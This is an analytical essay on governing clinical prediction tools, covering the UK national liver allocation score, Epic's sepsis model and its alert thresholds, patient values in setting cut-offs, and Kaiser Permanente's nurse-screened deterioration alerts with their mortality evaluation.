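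These before-and-after comparisons span a pandemic, and the score began at the same time as national sharing of livers. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of the gain came from national sharing or a better estimate of need, rather than from the prediction of life after transplant. The monitoring data also confirm that the age mix of patients receiving these livers shifted between periods. The median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56, so a change in who joined is unlikely to explain the shift.

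### Patients with liver cancer

For another reason, the score worked badly for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that begins in the liver. The statisticians built separate models for people with and without this cancer because the records came from different sources. The first version used 3,859 registrations without the cancer, from 2006 to 2012, and 660 with it, from 2009 to 2012.

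Critics ran the models twice on the same patient, changing only whether the patient had cancer, and the predicted survival on the waiting list was longer with cancer. A longer predicted survival without a transplant means a lower score, and in the scheme's first three years cancer patients "were rarely allocated livers by the TBS model", according to published criticism quoted by Narayanan and colleagues. They suggest that the cancer patients in the original data may have been younger or healthier in other respects. Neither set of weights looks odd by itself, so an expert reading them could easily miss the fault. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in The Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argued that patients and clinicians should be able to understand the basis of such decisions.

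Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), from transplant units in Leeds and London, replied in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's summary beneath the Narayanan essay, they credited the score with reducing deaths on the waiting list. They also pointed out that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could be a good reason to give some cancer patients lower priority, but it doesn't justify a model in which having cancer lengthens a patient's predicted life.

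The committee that monitors the scheme noticed how few offers cancer patients were getting, and in November 2019 the scheme's advisers agreed to review it. NHS Blood and Transplant did not change the estimates until October 2022. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked.

Clinical judgement played a large part in these repairs. When the statisticians recalculated the scores in 2020, a working group compared the results with clinical opinion and accepted them for cancer patients but not for the others. In May 2023, after discussion among the advisers, NHS Blood and Transplant removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer, although the factor was statistically significant. Acting as a group, clinicians could overrule the statistics for everyone on the list, but not for an individual patient.

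### Who writes the rule and who can depart from it

The Liver Advisory Group agrees one allocation policy for the whole country, whereas a hospital committee approves AI tools only for its own wards. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, its members include two clinicians from each liver transplant centre and a representative for children who need transplants. Each of the UK's seven centres has one vote, and so does the children's representative, for a total of eight. A majority vote binds the group, and the chair, a transplant professional whom NHS Blood and Transplant appoints, breaks ties. Officials from the health departments and the bodies that pay for transplants attend without a vote. The group is formally advisory, and senior staff at NHS Blood and Transplant make the final decisions.

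Those terms list no patient member. Patients had a separate channel, an annual meeting between the liver charities and NHS Blood and Transplant, which the chair of the Liver Advisory Group attended in 2021. In Manas's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025), the programme manager Laura Barton reports that every organ advisory group now has patient partners and that meetings are quorate only if they are present. She does not say whether they vote.

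The surgeon who would perform the transplant decides whether the liver suits the patient and can refuse it. The transplant team has 45 minutes to respond to an offer, and teams often decline. Half of all patients who received a named offer had two or more, 69 patients had at least 11, and one had 34. But the team may accept a named offer only for the patient named in it. If the surgeon declines because another of the team's patients needs the liver more, it goes to whoever is next on the national list.

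Centres can allocate some livers without using the score. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go first to the nearest centre, which can give them to any patient on its list. These made up 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, or about a quarter. They can be the best hope for a young patient with a low score, but they are roughly twice as likely to fail. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood. Its September 2025 response, *NLOS*, describes this discretion as a lifeline for some of its members.

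The Financial Times found no way for doctors to override the score or for patients to appeal it. A national panel considers people who fall outside the usual criteria for joining the list, but that is separate from moving up the list.

### A binding rule or a doctor's discretion

One argument for the rule is that it replaced a zonal system in which two equally ill people could have different chances of a transplant because of where they lived. Narayanan and colleagues add that individual doctors used to make transplant decisions without much formal reasoning or accountability. Doctors also owe loyalty to their own patients, and if every doctor could move a patient up the list, the best places might go to patients with the most persistent or senior doctors. A published formula treats the same facts in the same way in Edinburgh and London. It also lets outsiders find its faults, as happened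 with Harrison's calculator, whereas they could not have tested the private reasoning of seven transplant teams in a similar way.

However, the score measures survival and leaves out how illness affects patients' lives. One patient in the charities' joint statement waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year: "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another, who received a transplant at 27, had planned to end their life if it got any worse. Neither experience could raise a patient's rank, though a doctor who sees the patient every month knows about them.

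An error in a national rule also affects every centre at once. In September 2019 an untested change to the liver scheme was accidentally included with updates for kidneys and pancreases, and for eight days it changed the number of patients named on the matching lists. The cancer fault lasted for years, and a doctor who recognised it could do nothing about it when a liver was offered to a named patient.

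Even so, these failures are a weak argument for giving the choice back to each treating doctor. Quality of life matters to every patient on the list, so somebody has to compare one patient's itching in Glasgow with another's exhaustion in Birmingham. Neither doctor is well placed to do this, because each knows only their own patients. A better remedy is probably to let doctors appeal to clinicians who do not treat the patient, with published grounds for adding points. Doctors could then report what the formula misses, and patients would still be judged by a common standard. During the first wave of the pandemic, the health service went further and let centres give a liver offered for a named patient to any of their urgent patients, but it reversed this change after about three months.

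The official review of the scheme moved in this direction. PSC Support's response lists recommendations from a September 2025 draft, including an immediate appeals process, standard extra points for certain diagnoses and a public score calculator. The draft also proposed basing the score on need, with quality of life among the measures, and no longer using age as an unadjusted variable. If adopted, this would replace the goal the working unit chose in 2014. The review was complete by the end of 2025, and Manas wrote that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. The separate policy on who may join the list was revised in March 2026, but the listed changes concern patients with severe alcohol-related hepatitis, not the ranking.

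Any change to the score would still require a judgement about how much a young person's later decades should count relative to an older person's next few years. Counting whole lifetimes would put Nadia so far ahead that someone of Colin's age might rarely get a liver. Ignoring age would understate how soon Colin is likely to die. Narayanan and colleagues suggest letting the public decide roughly what mix of ages is fair and having statisticians constrain the formula to produce it.

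### Accountability for reasonableness

People who disagree about justice will not settle that by argument alone. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, proposed in the late 1990s that they might still accept the outcome of a fair process. Their test, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

- **Publicity:** anyone can learn what the decision is and the reasons for it.
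- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can all accept, would agree bear on the matter.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other conditions.

The liver scheme only partly meets the publicity condition, which requires reasons that people can find and follow, but it does far better than the commercial score in the American case. NHS Blood and Transplant publishes the policy, the list of factors, monitoring reports and the minutes of the Liver Advisory Group. In 2018 patients on the list were due to receive a letter about the change, according to PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*. But the charities said in 2025 that the weight of each factor was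 still unclear, and Meredith's experience suggests that the published papers had not reached even her doctors.

Saving lives and extending them are clearly relevant reasons. Excluding waiting time is also defensible, because research found that considering it did not help to meet any of the three goals. The five-year limit is harder to justify. The developers chose it because they lacked data on later years, but that gives a 28-year-old no reason to accept that those years of her life should not count. The limit could still be reasonable if longer forecasts were too unreliable to use, and the British Liver Trust stresses that survival is hard to predict. The developers would then need to make that argument openly and show how much the limit disadvantages younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues note that a 2024 paper by the developers discussed the limit without mentioning its effect on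 younger patients.

The scheme has been slow to meet the demand for revision and has hardly met the demand for appeals. Patients can take part in reviews. The 2025 review included a survey, and PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) advertised two online sessions for comments on the draft. The joint statement drew 103 signatures in a week. But nobody is obliged to respond to those who take part, as the group that gave the warning in 2015 discovered. Public participation also takes time. Narayanan and colleagues cite the public design of an American kidney allocation system. Participants found flaws that the developers had missed, but the process took ten years, during which a far worse system stayed in use.

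Enforcement is the weakest point. NHS Blood and Transplant follows up when transplant centres break the allocation rules, which makes doctors obey the formula but does not make the formula's owners answer objections. The 2025 review was not fully independent either. Manas thanks Doug Thorburn and the review committee for carrying it out, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Minutes of the Twelveth Meeting of the Liver Patient Groups and OTDT* (2021) list Thorburn as the Liver Advisory Group's chair at the time. His knowledge of the scheme must have helped, and the draft review did criticise the scheme. PSC Support understood from the draft that changes the advisers had already agreed were still outstanding after more than five years.

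## Setting the alert threshold: Epic's sepsis model in US hospitals

Epic Systems lets each American hospital that uses its sepsis model set the alert threshold, whereas all seven British liver transplant centres use one national formula. Epic decided what the model predicts and recommends a range of thresholds, but each hospital chooses how to balance false alerts against missed cases of sepsis.

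### A fast illness and a score every 15 minutes

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, which they try to start early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that adults have 1.7 million hospital stays for sepsis a year in the United States, and that mortality rises 4% with each hour's delay in treatment.

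Early sepsis is also easy to miss. Karandeep Singh, a doctor who helped test Epic's model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that clinicians can often be certain of sepsis only afterwards. Federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gives managers another reason to want an early warning.

Epic was well placed to supply a sepsis model, since 56% of American hospitals and health systems used its software in 2021. It released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a formula that adds up weighted facts from a patient's record and produces a new score every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

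The share of false alerts depends heavily on the threshold, according to Epic's own figures. A company report that Aquino cites in the magazine CAP Today gave a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. That is about five false alerts for every true one at the lower threshold, and one false alert for every true one at the higher.

### The 2021 test in Michigan

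In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. Some cells in the table were calculated by subtraction.

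| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

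In 660 of the 843 stays that the model caught, the patient received antibiotics in good time anyway. The alert might have made a difference in the remaining 183, or one stay for every 38 alerts.

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Singh attributes the difference to what the model was trained to predict. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, but the patients who most need an alert are those whose clinicians haven't recognised it.

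The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score by treating it. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study by Kamran and colleagues that counted only the scores from before treatment began. With that restriction, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should come before real use. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", but nurses and attending physicians should have a higher one. Epic said each health system has to balance missed cases against false alerts "for each type of user". It added that the model would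 probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, and that its customers have complete transparency into the model.

Different thresholds for different recipients make sense, because a false alert is less disruptive when it goes to a team whose job is to check on patients than when it takes a nurse away from another patient. But a higher threshold for nurses could only have added to the sepsis cases missed, which were already two-thirds of the total at a threshold of 6. Epic accepts that trade-off in general, but its statement does not show that any threshold would have worked well in Michigan. Hospitals also could not retrain the first version of the model, because its weights were fixed.

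Epic also pointed to research with better results, and at least one study reports them. Cull and colleagues tested the first version of the model on 11,512 inpatient encounters with a threshold of 5 and found a sensitivity of 86% and a positive predictive value of 34%. After the hospital switched on the alerts, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower. Dutta and colleagues warn that this before-and-after study could easily be biased because it used billing codes to identify sepsis. If staff who are watching for sepsis start to record milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases falls even if care has not improved.

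Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in one network, where the model's first version did worse at those with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The large referral hospital in the 2021 study may therefore have been a hard test for the model. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its onset.

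### The second version

The 2021 figures are for Epic's original model. In 2022 the company released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and can be retrained by a hospital on its own patients' records. It predicts sepsis using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires both failing organs and signs of a suspected infection. Epic reported that by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

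Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version did better than the old one at every site and every threshold. To compare the sites, the researchers looked for the score at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

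| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | About 7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | About 3 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 25% | 3 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 20% | 4 |

A hospital therefore can't copy its neighbour's setting. With Emory's 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and with Michigan's 14, Emory would get many more false alerts. Michigan's 13% looks no better than the 12% of 2021, but the system now achieves it while catching 60% of cases instead of 33%. (The comparison is rough, because the two studies defined sepsis differently.)

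The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The new version gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

At Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of the new version, using live patient data without showing clinicians the scores. The trial covered 198,494 encounters in 2024. The researchers compared the scores with three official definitions of sepsis, which gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases under the Sepsis-3 definition and flagged 21% of all encounters. The positive predictive value was 11% under that definition and 6% to 7% under the other two.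 The false alert rate a hospital measures therefore depends partly on which definition of sepsis it uses.

A threshold of 9 best balanced sensitivity against specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert. Like the statistical cut-off for ovarian tumours, it implies a value judgement. There were 33 encounters without sepsis for every one with it, so giving a percentage point of each measure equal weight means treating one caught case as worth about 33 false alerts. Clinicians might accept that many false alerts if each required a glance at the chart, but refuse them if each led to a full course of treatment. At every threshold, at least half of the patients flagged did not have sepsis.

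The burden of false alerts on staff looks heavier when researchers count alerts rather than patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Tufts Medical Center, did both for 31,951 hospital stays. It used the general version of the new model, without local retraining, and a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation. Counting each patient once, by their highest score, gave six false alerts for every true one and an AUC of 0.86. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours gave 24 false alerts for every true one and an AUC of 0.62. Local retraining would probably help. Dutta and colleagues' retrained model had an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions over eight hours, though they used a different method.

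Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, as St. Michael's in Toronto does with CHARTwatch, and Wong and colleagues recommended this in a 2026 study. In their simulation, an eight-hour silence after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts. But Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing lowered the AUC in their study from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. With an eight-hour silence, if a patient triggers a false alert at 8 a.m. and starts to develop sepsis at 2 p.m., the system will not alert anyone until 4 p.m. A hospital that sets a low threshold to catch more patients, then silences repeats to keep the number of alerts manageable, may still miss some of those patients.

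These three evaluations show that the second version predicts sepsis much better than the first, and that most of the patients it flags at a sensitive threshold will not develop sepsis. None of them measured whether the second version saves lives.

### When an alert becomes an order

The harm from a false alert depends on the hospital's protocol. If the protocol requires a nurse to check the patient, the alert wastes a few minutes. If it requires treatment, the alert can trigger an intervention that is dangerous for some patients.

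Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years ago Adam Hart, a nurse there for 14 years, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. As he listened to the ambulance report, the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

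Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear extra fluid, and he warned that a large amount might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. A hospital spokesperson told the magazine they could not comment on a specific case, but that the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's expertise and judgement. The article does not name the company that made the alert.

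This is one nurse's account, and it leaves open whether the woman had sepsis, but Hart's objection would stand either way. The model estimated her risk of sepsis, not whether fluids were safe for someone on dialysis, so even a perfectly accurate model could have led to the same order. The fault lay in a protocol, or in the charge nurse's reading of it, that went from a risk score to a treatment without checking the patient's kidneys. Even without AI, her very low blood pressure might have led to an order for fluids, but the charge nurse would have had to defend it on other grounds.

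According to the hospital's statement, its policy allows clinicians to set the alert aside. Hart's experience suggests that in practice this depended on his willingness to defy the colleague running the shift and on a doctor being within earshot.

Elsewhere the restriction may be formal. According to Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI*, the Wall Street Journal reported that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center in California could not depart from the Epic Sepsis Model's result without a doctor's approval. Healthcare Brew's article includes no response from the hospital. UC Davis Health told Scientific American that it had tried a different product, a chest sensor called BioButton, alongside its existing monitors and decided against adopting it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. That statement shows the hospital was willing to drop a tool, but it doesn't address the claim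 about the sepsis model.

Healthcare Brew also cites an early 2024 survey of 2,300 nurses by National Nurses United, the largest American nursing union. 40% said they could not override algorithmic predictions about patient outcomes. The union was campaigning against such tools at the time, so its respondents may not be typical of American nurses.

There is a reasonable case for requiring a doctor's approval, because sepsis kills quickly and a tired nurse working alone at night could dismiss a real alert with nobody there to notice the mistake. But the four health systems had three to seven false alerts for every true one, so nurses who correctly doubted the false ones would have to call a doctor several times for each real case. Some would probably stop calling and follow the protocol. If treatment waits until the doctor answers, the rule protects a patient like Hart's, but if the nurse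 must start the fluids first, approval may come too late.

### Whose values the threshold should reflect

Vendors, hospital managers and clinicians helped set these thresholds, but patients did not. In a 2022 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, the philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the imaging scientist Abhinav Jha object to leaving patients out. According to a summary by Stanford HAI, the AI research institute where Creel was a fellow, they conclude that the patient's values should come first.

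Their main example is breast cancer screening. A model estimates the probability of cancer from a mammogram, and someone must then decide whether that probability is high enough to call the woman back for more tests, usually a biopsy. Patients differ in how they weigh a missed cancer against a needless recall. A developer who sets one cut-off for everyone applies their own weighing to women who may not share it.

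Suppose Ruth and Elaine each have a 10% risk of cancer. Ruth considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, so by the threshold rule given earlier, she should be called back for a biopsy at any risk above 5%. Elaine has had two biopsies that found nothing and dreads another. She considers a missed cancer only four times as bad as a needless biopsy, so her threshold is 20%. No single cut-off suits both women, because at a 10% risk Ruth should have a biopsy and Elaine should not.

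Birch and his co-authors would accept either of two designs. In one, the software shows the probability, and the clinician sets the threshold with the patient. In the other, the patient fills in a questionnaire about risk, like those financial advisers give investors, and the software adjusts its recommendation to the answers. A clinician reads the image in both. When the group surveyed American patient-advocacy organisations, most respondents were comfortable with AI only if a human reader was also involved, and most disliked the idea that software or a doctor might hide uncertainty from them.

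The commentary describes several practical problems. The wording of a questionnaire can sway the answers. Many patients have not heard of overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have harmed them. Others have no settled preference or would rather not state one, so somebody still has to choose a default threshold for the software.

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raises a similar concern about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which generated treatment recommendations for people with cancer. Medicine has moved from "doctor knows best" towards decisions that doctors and patients share. McDougall argues that software with fixed and hidden value judgements could reverse this by putting the computer in the doctor's old role. She wants such systems to be "value-flexible", responding to each patient's goals. A man who would give up some months of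 life to spend fewer weeks in hospital might then see his options ranked differently. She also argues that a flexible system could help doctors and patients discuss what matters to them.

Ezio Di Nucci, another philosopher, replied that McDougall had confused AI with machine learning, overlooked what large datasets could do for personalised medicine, and failed to separate advice from decisions. Debrabander and Mertes later revisited their debate in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2021). Di Nucci's point about advice is the most relevant to hospital alerts. If a doctor is free to weigh a recommendation against the patient's wishes, the values built into the software need not determine the decision. This argument works for a cancer clinic with an hour for discussion, but less well where staff treat the output as an instruction, as the charge nurse in Nevada did before anyone had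 examined the woman.

### The case for one threshold

The case for a common threshold is stronger for sepsis than for breast screening. A woman can think about a mammogram for several days, but a patient with sepsis may be confused or unconscious, with no relative present, and the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Staff therefore need a rule they can use when they can't ask the patient or a relative.

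A false sepsis alert also affects other patients on the ward, because it takes nursing time away from them and adds to alert fatigue. Elaine, by contrast, bears most of the harm of her own needless biopsy, so it is reasonable to let her decide how much that harm counts. If every patient could choose a threshold for sepsis alerts, each might sensibly ask for a low one, and the staff would get more alerts than they could answer.

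Equal treatment is another reason not to set thresholds for individual patients, and it was also a reason for the national liver formula. Under individual thresholds, a nurse with two patients at the same risk would first see the one who had filled in the form more anxiously or had a daughter there to help.

Birch's first design also faces a technical obstacle, because it requires a probability that a doctor and patient can discuss, and Epic's scores from 0 to 100 are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A hospital would have to work out from its own records what risk each score corresponds to before it could tell a patient anything useful.

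These arguments support a common threshold for deciding whom a nurse should check, but they are a much weaker reason for treating everyone who crosses it the same way. A short examination imposes little on patients and usually requires no knowledge of their values. Fluids, intensive care and a tube in a vein impose more and are more likely to depend on those values, but by then someone at the bedside can ask the patient, call the family or notice a dialysis catheter. Hospitals could record in advance the wishes of patients who have already refused intensive care, so that an alert leads to a conversation about comfort. A hospital that separates checking from treatment can use one threshold for the whole ward and still leave room for what Birch and McDougall want. The protocol at St. Rose, as Hart describes it, combined the two steps.

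Choosing a common threshold still involves a value judgement, and patients could help make it. A hospital could ask a panel of former patients how many false alarms they would tolerate to catch one more case, and publish their answer alongside the threshold it chose.

### Labelling the values in clinical AI

Values In the Model, a proposal published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, would make such judgements visible by adding a label to each clinical AI tool that describes how the tool behaves when values conflict. In one of its examples, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital, in a country where hospitals earn money for each scan, recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious conditions, while a system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physiotherapy. Both recommendations are medically defensible, and neither the patient nor the doctor can tell from the screen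 whose interests shaped the advice.

To produce the labels, the proposal's supporters would write a large set of short clinical cases in which reasonable people disagree. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would say what they would do, and testers would then give the same cases to the AI. The label might show that a tool's answers usually match those of most insurers and often differ from those of most patients, or that they lean towards intervention. In a trial case about feeding a young woman with anorexia against her will, 47% of clinicians prioritized her autonomy and 53% prioritized preventing harm. Fourteen language models also gave differing answers.

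The method suits systems that write advice better than it suits a sepsis score, which contains no statements about autonomy or cost. For a score, most of the value judgement is in the threshold and the protocol. A useful label would describe both, with plain figures where possible. Using the results from Tufts, it could state that at a score of 25 the system catches 62 in 100 patients with sepsis, and that about six in seven of the patients it flags do not have sepsis. It could also name the committee that chose 25, the treatment that an alert sets off and the staff who may depart from that treatment. Epic could not write most of that label, because the answers differ between hospitals, and each hospital would have to revise its own label whenever it retrained the model or moved the threshold.

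## Nurses who screen alerts before bedside staff see them: Kaiser Permanente and Duke

Hospitals that use Epic's sepsis model have to choose between missing more cases and sending more false alerts to the ward. Kaiser Permanente tries to ease this trade-off at its northern California hospitals by hiding the score from ward staff. An off-site nurse sees each alert first, reads the patient's record and then contacts the hospital. A nurse who can decide that no call is needed helps determine which alerts reach bedside staff, as does whoever set the alert threshold.

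Kaiser Permanente insures patients and runs hospitals, including 21 in its Northern California region. All 21 use an early warning system called the Advance Alert Monitor.

### From an hourly score to a doctor's decision

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes Kaiser's system. Every hour, software estimates each ward patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. Deterioration means an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward, among patients who want resuscitation if their heart stops. The model is a logistic regression, a weighted formula like Epic's first sepsis model. Its inputs include laboratory results, vital signs, chronic illnesses and time already spent in hospital. Kaiser's researchers fitted the formula to 649,418 hospital stays from 2010 to 2013, about 3% of which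 involved a deterioration. The software also scores patients who have declined resuscitation, but not those who have chosen comfort care only.

The alert threshold is a 12-hour risk of 8%. By the threshold rule given earlier, 0.08 = *c*/(*b* + *c*), so *b* = 11.5*c*, and a hospital that alerts at 8% is acting as if catching one deterioration justified up to 11.5 false alerts. A ward nurse with several patients might find that too many, but screening lowers *c* because a false alert interrupts the ward only if the remote nurse passes it on. Even at this threshold, the model catches only 49% of deteriorations. It produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

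Suppose Rosa, who is 71, is recovering from bowel surgery, and at 2 a.m. her estimated risk reaches 9%.

1. A remote nurse gets the alert and reviews Rosa's record.
2. The remote nurse contacts the rapid response nurse at Rosa's hospital, whose job is to go to ward patients who may be in trouble. The two review the case together.
3. The rapid response nurse carries out a structured assessment and contacts Rosa's doctor.
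4. The doctor can start a rescue plan, which may include an early move to intensive care, or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.
5. The remote nurse keeps checking Rosa's record to see whether the hospital has followed the protocol.

The rapid response nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient, consult the doctor and write a standard note in the record, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a summary by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). It reports that compliance has consistently been above 90%. The alerts come up to 12 hours ahead, and Kaiser designed them not to need the immediate response that a cardiac arrest does.

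Kaiser decided that each hospital needed 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses. At 40 hours each, that is exactly enough to keep one on duty for all 168 hours of the week, with no cover for holidays or illness. Across 21 hospitals, this makes about 88 full-time posts, not counting the remote team. The rapid response nurses have no regular patients, and the system handles only about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day, so they have time to visit other high-risk patients without waiting for an alert.

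A permanent oversight committee, similar to the ones Kaiser already had for critical care and cardiac arrests, works to improve the process. It uses dashboards to share data between hospitals and holds calls where the hospitals compare methods.

### Why Kaiser took the scores off the ward's screens

Kaiser began by showing deterioration scores directly to clinicians, without nurses screening them first. According to *Piloting electronic medical record-based early detection of inpatient deterioration in community hospitals*, one of the pilot's two aims was to show that hospital doctors could receive the scores in real time. From November 2013, dashboards at two hospitals showed clinicians a new score every six hours.

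The results encouraged Kaiser's leaders to extend the system to the other 19 hospitals. Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, report that Kaiser removed the scores from frontline clinicians' dashboards and placed a remote nurse between the software and the rapid response team. Escobar and colleagues attribute the change to alert fatigue. In Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020), Gabriel Escobar says that trained nurses "curated" the alerts to spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions.

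The remote team also made the response more uniform. Software can record that a doctor opened an alert, but a nurse who follows the record afterwards can see whether anyone examined the patient and remind the hospital if nobody has. Paulson and colleagues report that the expansion standardised rapid response staffing, rescue procedures and palliative care across the hospitals. Sharing one remote team among 21 hospitals makes it more affordable, but Escobar and colleagues accept that many hospitals could not afford one.

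At the pilot hospitals, ward doctors could see on the dashboard that a patient's risk had risen from 2% to 7%. Under the current design, such a rise triggers no alert, and ward doctors no longer see the number.

### What the evaluation compared

Kaiser switched the system on at the 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. The three hospitals where the researchers expected the most deaths and other outcomes went first, in random order. The order of the other 16 depended on practical matters, such as where the training teams were available.

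Escobar and colleagues examined 548,838 hospitalisations that began outside intensive care. They recalculated the scores from stored records, so they could also identify patients who would have triggered an alert before their hospital had the system. Patients reached the threshold in 43,949 hospitalisations. Of these, 15,487 took place at hospitals where the system was running and 28,462 at hospitals where it was not yet.

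The main analysis left out the two pilot hospitals because their protocol had been different. Each of the other 19 hospitals supplied comparison patients from before its own launch and intervention patients from after it. AHRQ's summary wrongly describes the intervention group as coming from the two pilot hospitals and the comparison group as coming from the others.

Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died where the system was running, compared with 20.4% where it was not. After the researchers adjusted for age, illness, trends over time and differences between hospitals, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Patients at hospitals using the system were also less likely to need intensive care, and survivors left hospital sooner. The unadjusted death rate was lower after the launch at all 19 hospitals, though the last to launch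 had only 71 qualifying hospitalisations by the end of the study. The first three to launch supplied nearly half of the intervention group.

Attending to patients with alerts could have left less care for others on the ward. The researchers found no sign of extra deaths among patients who never reached the threshold (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02), although these patients went home very slightly later.

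The figure Kaiser quotes most often, 520 deaths avoided a year, is easy to misread because it is an estimate for the whole hospital system, and 12 of the 19 hospitals did not start using the alert system until 2018 or later. The estimated difference in mortality was 3.8 percentage points, or about 590 fewer deaths over the whole study among the 15,487 hospitalisations where the alert system was running. The 520 also fits poorly with the article's other figures of 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients and about 153,000 hospitalisations a year, which multiply to about 460. The higher number would fit if the calculation had included patients admitted straight to intensive care, whom the alert system did not cover.

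The confidence interval, 209 to 831 deaths a year, is wider than this discrepancy. Kaiser Permanente nevertheless wrote, when the programme won a national award, that the study had found the system "responsible for" preventing 520 deaths a year. The Joint Commission's award announcement, *Eisenberg Award Recipients*, gives a range of 550 to 3,020 lives saved over four years.

### The model, the nurse screen and the extra staff

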